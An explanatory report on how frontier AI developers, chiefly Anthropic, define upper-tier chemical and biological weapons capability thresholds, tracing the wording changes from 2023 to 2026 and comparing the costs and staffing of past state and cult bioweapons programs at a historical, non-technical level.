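# State Weapons Programs and Well-Resourced Groups in AI Capability Thresholds

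## What is an upper-tier weapons threshold?

An upper-tier weapons threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer commits to protect a model more strongly. The companies that build the most capable models set such thresholds in their published safety policies. The upper-tier threshold is usually the point at which a model would help people who already have expertise, staff and money, such as a government weapons program or a funded team of scientists, develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some developers instead define it as the point at which a model would help develop new kinds of weapons. A lower threshold covers help to people with little training.

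METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first one that September. They are usually called "frontier safety policies", where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Besides weapons, most of the policies cover cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research.

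### The if-then rule

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, set in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic (2026), in the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, describes the principle as an if-then commitment, in which the company adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, guard against misuse by customers. Others guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could use the weights to run the model on other computers without the filters.

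Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, sets out the procedure most clearly. Staff first asked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. It counted as notably more capable if there had been a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of new techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated.

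If the answer was yes, a fuller round of evaluation followed. Staff identified the most likely threat models, meaning who might attack, how, which missing ability a model could supply, and what harm would follow. They ran tests on those points, including on versions of the model without refusal training, because a real attacker might use prompts to get past its refusals or steal the weights. They also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then received a written report and made the decision.

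In that decision, the burden was on Anthropic to show that the model fell well short of the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold and put the stronger protections in place, while checking that the model did not need even stronger ones. A company can therefore adopt the protections without ever finding that a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic warned in a footnote of a possibly long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule it out.

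Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before a trial of that length ends. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that in such cases it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. A developer's decision to do so is therefore fairly weak evidence that its model can do what the threshold describes.

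A developer can also declare a threshold met based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 that concerned AI research, not weapons. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted acceleration of AI progress, based on the models it expected to build. In a technical report dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because that threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers a doubling in the rate of progress that the company observes *or expects*. The weapons thresholds in the same document have no such clause and concern what AI systems are able to do.

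### Uplift depends on who is asking

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it. The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the model.

Suppose a hospital gives the same records to an undergraduate and a professor of statistics and asks each whether a new ward routine has shortened patients' stays. In this invented example, the undergraduate working alone might have a 10% chance of producing a sound analysis within a month. With a language model to explain the methods, write the code and catch mistakes, that chance rises to 60%, while the professor's rises from 95% to 97%. The student's uplift is 50 percentage points and the professor's is 2, even though the model may have given them both the same answers.

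The model could still help the professor. She might finish in two days instead of two weeks. She might also use it on a problem that no statistician has solved, where her chance of succeeding alone is close to zero and the student would not know where to begin. A test that measured only whether she completed the hospital's analysis would miss both gains.

A threshold has to name or imply an actor. The claim that a model "helps with biological weapons" can be true for one person and false for another, so no test could settle it without specifying who is being helped. For example, in METR's extracts from the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, one line sets the biological threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". That line doesn't specify an actor, but a fuller passage identifies one, an individual with only introductory experience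 of biology.

Most lower thresholds refer to a similar kind of person, a novice with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and no weapons expertise. OpenAI uses the word "novice" for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". This group is narrower than the general public but still enormous.

A threshold needs to define its baseline as carefully as its actor. For its 2025 novice threshold, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to a model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. OpenAI's comparison, as METR quotes it, is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A fixed year helps developers notice cumulative uplift, which they might miss if they compared each model only with the one before it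 and saw only small increases. The choice of year also matters. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two dates, so the same model could show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its comparison is hard to make in practice. For novices, one can at least imagine comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. A state program's baseline, though, would have to include its own scientists, laboratories and files, most of which outsiders never see.

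### Helping more people, or enabling worse harm

Anthropic's policy of 2025 had two weapons thresholds, one above the other:

- **CBRN-3:** a model can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
- **CBRN-4:** a model can substantially raise the weapons-development capabilities of a moderately resourced state program that already has expert teams.

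The upper threshold is newer than the lower one. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, and according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the state-program threshold was added in March 2025. In 2026 the company replaced both thresholds with CB-1, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

A model can be well past the lower threshold and still far from the upper one, because it can clear up a beginner's confusions without giving an expert team any new information. This is why Anthropic still had to assess the upper threshold separately once it treated the lower one as passed.

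The two thresholds also reflect different worries. Anthropic's stated reason for CBRN-3 is that the capability could greatly increase the number of actors able to do this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defenses to improve by as much. The damage itself is of a known kind, and helping people who are already skilled hardly changes how many could cause it. The worry behind the higher threshold is that a group already able to do serious harm becomes able to do something worse.

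OpenAI bases its levels on this difference. In the definitions METR reproduces, a "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High by meaningfully helping novices create *known* threats. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* threat.

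A crude formula helps to keep the two worries apart:

expected harm = number of capable actors × chance that each one tries and succeeds × damage per success

Helping novices increases the number of capable actors, while helping with novel weapons increases the damage per success. A tenfold increase in either has the same effect on the product, so neither kind of help is worse by definition. The formula leaves out many factors, such as deterrence and the chance that the police notice. Deciding which kind of help belongs in the higher tier requires judging how large each increase would be and who is likely to try.

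Developers define the upper tier differently. Microsoft's framework, as excerpted by METR, has four risk levels. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, *or* if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to produce and deliver a known one. The next level down, "High", covers help to experts with novel threats and to moderately skilled actors with known ones. Helping an expert with a known threat rates only "Medium". So in Microsoft's framework, lowering the skill required can be as serious as raising the worst possible harm.

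Anthropic's CBRN-4 is also hard to classify, because its examples include both novel weapons design and a dramatic reduction in technical barriers, which could simply let a weaker state program catch up with what stronger ones did long ago. "Upper-tier" is therefore best understood as a threshold's position in a policy, above the threshold for novices. Upper-tier thresholds usually refer to expert actors, state actors or novel weapons, but not always to all three.

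### What the law requires

These policies began as voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve published policies by the end of 2025, so not all of the companies had followed through. A company can also rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In version 2.2, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. For upper-tier thresholds, version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

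Laws have begun to require companies to set thresholds, but so far they let each company decide where to put them. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds that the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Anthropic counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws that are starting to require published frameworks, and it addresses such laws in a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy.

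The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory whose model has reached its threshold for novices therefore needs a higher one. The code does not require that higher tier to be defined by reference to a state program or an expert team.

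The United States has no comparable federal statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead in early December 2026 without comprehensive federal legislation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk-based framework, but the law firm thinks divided government makes the bills' scope and timing uncertain.

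The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

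## Which actors do the top thresholds name, and how has the wording changed?

The law lets each company choose its own thresholds, so the company also chooses the actor they describe. Anthropic has published four descriptions of its top weapons threshold. The first, a sketch from 2023, described no attacker. The March 2025 version named a state weapons program, but that wording was removed less than eleven months later. The current text, from May 2026, describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. The lower threshold has been much steadier. Its actor, a person or group with something like an undergraduate science degree, is the same in July 2026 as in March 2025.

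### A sketch without an attacker

In the first version of the policy, AI Safety Levels (ASLs) applied to models as well as to protections. Anthropic classified a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks. The model could raise that risk by spreading capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. ASL-3 therefore covered both an increase in the number of attackers and an increase in the severity of attacks. Anthropic later split these between two thresholds.

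Anthropic addressed states in a footnote. It expected AI to raise the risk first from non-state attackers, such as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. It excluded about ten groups that have a state's resources or backing. Anthropic would "consider measures" for those groups and for states at higher levels, so states belonged to the upper tier from the beginning, but only because the lower tier excluded them. The footnote doesn't identify the ten groups or explain the count.

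Anthropic called its description of the next level, ASL-4, "an early guess". For misuse, it guessed that AI would by then be the main danger to national security in some important field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Security professionals who talked about cybersecurity, for example, would mostly mean attacks that used AI. Anthropic added that a related criterion could be whether releasing such a system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. The document's general definition of a catastrophe started far lower, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

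This threshold would have been difficult to use. Whether AI is the primary source of risk in an area depends on what attackers have already done with it, so a developer couldn't determine this by testing a new model before release. One could at least try to forecast the number of deaths, but would first have to decide who was going to use the model, and the sketch included no guidance on that.

Anthropic also summed up an ASL-4 system as one "more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern". That idea disappeared in 2025 and returned in a different form in 2026.

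### CBRN-4 and its two definitions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped that commitment and added CBRN-4. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it preferred to reconsider the whole list each time it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 therefore defined CBRN-4 without specifying a test for it in advance. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet described. On its website, the company presented version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates".

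The policy's main table defines CBRN-4 as the ability to substantially uplift the CBRN development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". It gives three examples of such uplift:

- designing novel weapons
- substantially accelerating existing processes
- dramatically reducing technical barriers.

This is the version of CBRN-4 that people usually have in mind, and the state program is clearly the one receiving the help.

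Appendix C of the same document repeats that sentence and adds that Anthropic "currently" defines the threshold as uplifting a team with skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists, so that the team can approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". Here the state-backed team is the standard that the junior team has to reach. The junior team doesn't have to work for a government, so a private group with the same skills would also fit the definition.

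The same model can meet one definition and not the other. A model that can pass on everything an established weapons team knows, but produces no new ideas, could help a group of junior biologists a great deal, which is the appendix's criterion. A state program that already employs good experts would learn little from it, so it might not meet the main table's definition. A model that makes original suggestions only a very experienced scientist could judge and use could meet the main table's definition but not the appendix's, because it would help the state program a great deal, while the junior team might be unable to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

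One could reconcile the two by reading a "moderately resourced" state as one whose "expert teams" consist of people with fairly new PhDs, and the threshold as being about raising a weak state program to the level of a strong one. The example about reducing technical barriers fits this reading, because a strong program has already overcome those barriers. But it is hard to count entry-level biologists as a relevant expert team, and the appendix never mentions that they belong to a state program.

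If the main table and the appendix do conflict, the appendix is more authoritative, because Anthropic introduces the table as a summary and states that the thresholds "are available in full in Appendix C". The familiar description of CBRN-4 as a threshold about helping states therefore summarizes a definition that, read strictly, doesn't require any state to receive help.

The appendix also covers fewer kinds of weapon than the table. CBRN-4 applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the working definition refers only to biologists and a bioweapons team. It has no equivalent for a nuclear program, where the relevant junior staff would be physicists and engineers. For the three other kinds of weapon, there was no stated way to decide when a model had reached CBRN-4.

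CBRN-4 also had no minimum level of harm and no baseline of its own, since the comparison with the online resources of 2023 was part of the novice threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) left the text of CBRN-4 unchanged. According to a footnote in that version, the policy in general "aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023", so 2023 is probably the right year for CBRN-4 too.

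Anthropic also attached no budget to "moderately resourced". It uses a similar phrase elsewhere in version 2.1, in a footnote about testing, where it describes techniques for improving a model's performance as widely accessible if "a moderately resourced group" could use them without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. That footnote concerns what people might do to a model after it has been released or stolen, not how much money a weapons program has.

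### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold called "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", now known as CB-2. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

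The new wording replaced "state" with the general term "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. The example keeps "moderately resourced" from CBRN-4 and still refers to experts, but the team could belong to a government, a company or a terrorist group. Other kinds of actor could also count, because this is only an example.

The description of the help also changed. CBRN-4 was about development capabilities, while version 3.0 covered everything up to deployment. Anthropic also now used the same phrase, "significantly help", for both of its weapons thresholds, which differed mainly in the harm the weapon could do.

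The definition didn't contain the word "novel", although the title did. Taken literally, it covered any chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, including one already developed. Anthropic may have thought that only a new weapon could do so much harm, which would make the title and the definition equivalent in practice, but it didn't say so.

In February 2026, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both its lower and upper weapons thresholds, so neither now covers a model that helps somebody build a nuclear weapon. In version 1.0, Anthropic had already acknowledged that some of the four domains would become "more or less relevant for evaluation over time". The company describes the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and has a separate usage policy for other concerns, so the removal doesn't imply that it permits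 customers to work on such weapons.

### The current text, phrase by phrase

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective May 26, 2026, replaced the February wording after three months. Version 3.4, effective July 8, is the latest known version and lists no further change to the threshold.

A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic regards the need for their expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. In Anthropic's more practical restatement, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for the whole job, from designing an agent to deploying it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic defines catastrophic harm, a well-resourced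 team, "otherwise" and a small number in four short footnotes.

The earlier versions were about how much a model helped, while the current one is about whether the team still needs the specialist. A model that made a specialist twice as productive wouldn't meet this definition unless it also allowed a team without one to succeed. "Functionally" presumably means that the model doesn't need to know everything the specialist knows or work the same way, as long as the team can get an equivalent result without her.

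The phrase about the "primary barrier" contains the factual claim that a shortage of expertise is the main thing preventing people from developing such weapons. For some weapons, money, materials, or the difficulty of managing a secret project could matter more. If so, a model with all the specialist's knowledge still wouldn't enable the team to finish the weapon, and it wouldn't meet the practical restatement of the threshold.

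Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a program "with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. It says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. The wording changed from "moderately resourced" in February to "well-resourced" in May, but the February text gives no budget, so it is unclear whether the imagined team became richer. Some private groups could raise millions of dollars, and nothing in the footnote requires a government.

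The recent PhDs in the new footnote have about the same starting skill as the "entry-level PhD biologists" in the 2025 appendix, although the footnote doesn't restrict them to biology. The standard they have to reach is also similar. In 2025 it was that of a world-class state-backed team, and now it is that of a team with a world-leading specialist on its staff. The appendix's definition of CBRN-4 remains in modified form, but the main table's definition, which referred to a state program, is gone.

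The team has to be able to complete the project "end-to-end". The threshold isn't met if the team would still have to recruit the specialist for one essential stage, even if a model removed the need for her at most stages. The team's members can still do whatever work they are capable of, and the model only has to fill the gap left by the missing specialist. Anthropic lists the stages "as relevant", which allows for projects that don't involve all of them.

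The footnote on the number of specialists reads only "E.g., hundreds." Anthropic doesn't explain whether this is a worldwide total or a figure for each specialty. The team would need to recruit only one specialist from this pool.

An AI model that can replace a specialist removes a much more serious obstacle for a hostile group when such specialists are very rare than when they are common, even if their skill is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one specialist in a hundred would agree to work for the group. If there were 300 specialists in the world, only 3 would agree, and the group would have to find them without approaching too many of the other 297, any of whom might call the police. If there were 30,000, the group would have 300 potential recruits and could probably manage without AI.

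Another footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic asks whether the team would have needed the specialist if no later models existed. This baseline matters because many developers release models. Suppose that by the end of 2026 a competitor's model could already do half of the specialist's work, and a new Claude model could do all of it. The new model would add only the remaining half compared with what was already available in 2026, but under the 2023 baseline it counts as replacing the specialist completely.

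Anthropic said in 2023 that it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which every developer could excuse its own dangerous models by pointing to the others'. The current baseline is slightly less strict because it includes the best models of 2023, while the original excluded all other advanced AI systems.

The wording is slightly inconsistent, because the threshold refers to expertise that is "currently" the primary barrier while the footnote sets the comparison in 2023. If AI models gradually make expertise less scarce, it might eventually stop being the primary barrier, and a strict reader could then argue that no model meets the definition. The fixed baseline suggests that Anthropic intends barriers that AI has lowered since 2023 to still count.

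The weapons in question are those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". COVID-19 killed millions of people, so this is close to the millions of deaths in the 2023 sketch. But "consequences" could also include economic damage and disruption, and Anthropic doesn't explain how to weigh these harms against each other.

### What changed between versions

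The table sets out the wordings side by side. CBRN-4 has two columns because its two definitions differ.

| | 1.0 (2023), sketch of ASL-4 | 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), main table | 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), Appendix C | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | None given | Moderately resourced state programs | A team, with no owner given | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | A well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars |
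| **Starting skill** | None given | Relevant expert teams | Entry-level PhD biologists | Expert-backed | Support from recent PhDs from top programs |
| **Kind of help** | AI becomes the primary source of risk in a major area | Substantial uplift, such as novel design, acceleration or lower barriers | Enough to approximate a world-class, state-backed team | Significant help to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Substitution for a world-leading specialist across the whole task |
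| **Severity** | Possibly millions of deaths | None given | None given | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| **Weapon types** | Biological weapons and cyberattacks, as examples | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| **Baseline** | A world without other advanced AI systems | Probably 2023 | Probably 2023 | None in the definition | The best AI models of 2023 |

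Anthropic wrote that its May 2026 update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", but didn't explain what was wrong with the February wording. The company had described its April edits to the AI research threshold as mostly clarifications, and in July it included a paragraph explaining another change to that threshold. It didn't describe the May change to the weapons threshold as a clarification, so "revises" probably means a change of substance.

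The most likely problem with the February text is that "significantly help" is a vague standard when the people being helped are already experts. A good model helps an expert team with nearly everything, including reading, coding and paperwork, so it would be hard to say when that help had become significant. Whether the team could manage without a particular kind of specialist is a clearer question, even if it is hard to answer.

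Whether the current threshold is higher or lower than the February one depends on the model. A model would meet only the February definition if it gave an expert team substantial help towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needed a leading specialist for part of the work. If a model let the team do without the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, it would meet only the current definition. Partial help will usually come before complete replacement, so the current wording will probably be harder to meet in most cases, despite its lower standard of harm.

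The purpose of the top threshold has also changed. CBRN-4 was mainly about making already dangerous groups more dangerous. CB-2 still concerns very harmful weapons, but the danger is that a rare ability would spread. Once a model crosses the threshold, any team with enough money and some recent PhDs could attempt a project that previously required recruiting one of a few hundred people. In the formula for expected harm, this increases the number of actors able to cause the most damage.

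Acceleration is no longer a separate way to reach the threshold. A state program might already employ the necessary specialists and need ten years to develop a new weapon. A model that cut this to four years would clearly have counted as "substantially accelerating existing processes" under the 2025 main table. Under the current text, it counts only if it could also stand in for the specialists. The two abilities may often go together, since a model good enough to save leading experts six years might well be good enough to replace some of them. But a model could also save most of that time on routine work, such as data analysis, without being able to replace an expert's judgment.

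The omission matters most for states. A strong state is the actor most likely to have the specialists already, so it would gain the least from a substitute for them and the most from acceleration. Dropping the word "state" doesn't by itself exclude anyone, since the threshold concerns what a model can do and a government could use a model that met it. But together the two changes leave out the case of an established program that moves faster.

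A second gap lies in the middle of the scale. The lower threshold covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the upper one covers novel development, so a model that helped only trained scientists, and only with existing weapons, would reach neither. CBRN-4 might have covered such a model, because "existing processes" and "technical barriers" don't have to involve anything new. The gap is narrower in practice because Anthropic's filters for the lower threshold also hinder trained scientists, unless the company has exempted them as trusted users. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve these protections.

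### Acceleration and "top-tier states" in the research threshold

Both of the missing elements, acceleration and states, appear elsewhere in the same policy. Its threshold for automated research and development covers AI systems that could take over all the work of large teams of leading researchers, or "dramatically accelerate" it. The threshold applies in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

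At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that AI won't much increase any user's chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the user has the support of one of the "top-tier states". The threshold is not limited to chemical and biological weapons. As worded, it would cover a model that dramatically accelerated a major power's nuclear weapons research.

In practice, though, a model could speed up weapons research enormously without triggering the threshold. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, and both of its conditions for meeting the threshold concern AI research. One is that its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

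Anthropic concentrates on AI research partly because it believes the field suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than others. It also argues that faster AI research could produce all the other threats very quickly, so an early warning there would also serve as a warning of the others. This second argument is plausible if general progress in AI is what eventually makes models useful to weapons programs. It is weaker for a specialized ability that might arrive without faster progress overall, for instance if a developer trained a model on unusually good data from one scientific field.

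CB-2 has no equivalent of the cost condition. A model counts as replacing Anthropic's researchers only if it does so at a competitive price, but it can count as replacing a weapons specialist at any price the team can afford. This makes sense because a company can always keep employing people, while a hostile group may be unable to find a specialist at all, and so could still benefit from a substitute that cost several times a specialist's salary.

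### The actors at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, like Anthropic, leave states out of their top thresholds. In the definitions that METR reproduced in December 2025, both companies' "Critical" levels cover helping an expert create a novel threat. Neither company specifies how much money the expert has, or whether they work in a team or for a government.

In OpenAI's definition, the model helps someone who is already an expert do something new, whereas in Anthropic's it supplies expertise that a team lacks. A model that gave a leading scientist one valuable new idea could reach OpenAI's Critical level while remaining well below CB-2, because it would not help a team without such a scientist. The reverse is less likely, because a model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout a project would almost certainly also be able to help an expert develop a novel threat,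 unless "expert" means only someone already at the very top of the field.

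## What did past weapons programs cost, and whom did they employ?

Anthropic's current threshold rests on the claim that a well-funded team's main obstacle is a shortage of expertise. Past weapons programs offer a rough check on this claim, because some had a great deal of money and still disappointed their funders. Five biological programs are especially useful for comparison: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa, and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult.

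The figures on cost and staffing are poor. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all Soviet documents from the time remain classified, and that the officers who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny it. Most of what historians know comes from scientists in the program's civilian branch, who had no access to top-level decisions. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, had to report before the state auditor had finished with the accounts of the South African program.

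### Five biological programs

The United States began studying the feasibility of biological weapons in 1941 and started offensive work in the autumn of 1943, when it built the first laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. George Merck, the drug company president who oversaw the wartime effort, reported in 1946 that the effort's main organization had 3,900 people at its peak, nearly all from the Army and Navy. President Nixon ended the program in November 1969.

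Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) write in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* that after those decades the United States could research, produce and test biological weapons but had none that suited its military's doctrine or needs. The program was a low priority for most of its life. Its managers coordinated badly, their superiors reorganized it several times, and projects stopped and started with the funding.

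The Soviet program was much larger and lasted more than twice as long. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates its start to 1928 and a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans such weapons. The Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health ran many of the facilities, and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organization, ran others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus a large military testing ground. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a slightly higher count of five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants.

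Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put the whole workforce at about 60,000. A total that large must include many guards, builders and factory workers. President Yeltsin promised to abolish the program in 1992, but Leitenberg writes that outsiders still don't know whether or when it completely ended.

Iraq's program began inside its intelligence service, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group treats 1960 to 1985 as the early years and 1985 to 1991 as a period of "near-realization", so the serious effort lasted about six years. It ended with the Gulf War and the inspections that followed, and the group concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its capability for weapons of mass destruction in 1991.

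South Africa's apartheid government ran a chemical and biological program called Project Coast. Burgess and Purkitt, in a paper for a US Air Force institute, date it from 1981 to 1993. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes professors, doctors, dentists and veterinarians who worked through universities, laboratories and front companies, with help from an international network. Journeyman Pictures, in its blurb for the documentary *Chemical Warfare*, gives a staff of 200 and a cost of 100 million rand. These figures are only a rough guide because a film distributor is not an authority on public accounts.

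The South African figure is hard to convert into today's dollars because the rand lost most of its value against the dollar during those years. At the 1981 exchange rate, 100 million rand was about $115 million, or about $420 million today. At the 1993 rate, it was about $31 million, or about $70 million today. Most of the spending probably came in the late 1980s, since the program had to build its laboratories first. On that assumption, the best guess is between $100 million and $150 million in today's dollars.

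Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a well-funded group without state backing. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological program the most extensive yet uncovered outside a government. Investigators for the US Senate reported in 1995 that the cult had assets of more than $1 billion. This is an upper limit on its weapons spending, which was surely far smaller.

The table uses the definition of "working weapon" from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University. She counts a weapon as working only if its use can produce mass casualties, so an agent alone doesn't qualify, however lethal it is. The roundtable discusses her book about these five programs, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The last row adds a nuclear program for comparison.

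| Program | Years | Money at the time | In today's dollars | People | Sites | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1943–1969 | Irregular funding at low priority | No firm total | 3,900 at the wartime peak | Several, with Fort Detrick at the center | Working weapons that didn't suit the military |
| **Soviet Union** | 1928 to at least 1992 | Very large, but still secret | No firm total | About 60,000, by Alibek's estimate | 40 to 55 | Working weapons of older types |
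| **Iraq** | Mainly 1985–1991 | No firm total | No firm total | No firm total; loyalty often outweighed training | Several | No working weapon |
| **South Africa** | 1981–1993 | About 100 million rand | $70–420 million, probably $100–150 million | About 200 | A main laboratory and front companies | Assassination weapons, but no working weapon in the sense above |
| **Aum Shinrikyo** | Early 1990s | Group assets above $1 billion; weapons spending far lower | Group assets above $2 billion | A small team of members | Tokyo, later Mount Fuji | No working biological weapon |
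| **Libya (nuclear)** | 1970s to 2003 | About $100 million to one supplier | $180–200 million | No firm total | Several | No weapon |

### How much more a nuclear program costs

American officials estimated that Libya paid $100 million to the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, for nuclear equipment and designs. In today's money, this is probably more than South Africa spent on all of Project Coast. The purchases covered only part of what Libya would have needed for a bomb, and much of the equipment was still unused when Libya gave up the project in 2003.

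The South African government that ran Project Coast also secretly built six nuclear bombs. When President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993, he put their cost at 700 to 800 million rand, seven or eight times the figure for Project Coast before adjusting for inflation. A generous budget for a covert biological laboratory might therefore be far too small for a nuclear program, and a phrase like "moderately resourced" can't refer to the same sum for both.

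The South African figure is also low by nuclear standards, and other governments have spent more without getting a weapon. Money was only part of Libya's problem. Eden describes a study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer of the failed nuclear programs in Iraq and Libya. In both countries, scientists and officials feared the dictator and gave him unrealistic schedules and progress reports. A leader who receives such reports can't tell which project deserves more money, and his subordinates have little reason to explain what has gone wrong.

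### Why money and staff numbers predicted so little

The clearest evidence comes from the two largest programs, the Soviet and the American. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the Soviet head start at 20 years, but argues that by the 1960s the two programs had achieved about the same. According to Zilinskas, some officials in the Soviet defense ministry thought in the late 1960s that their program wasn't solving problems and that the country's growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary.

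The Soviet government then greatly expanded the program to exploit genetic engineering. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the program's last 20 years produced no weapon based on genetically engineered agents, despite the new buildings, staff and money. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet stockpiles of 1990 still consisted of older types. He also finds that nearly every direction of the later research had already appeared in the American program before 1969, so the new institutes mostly pursued old ideas with better methods.

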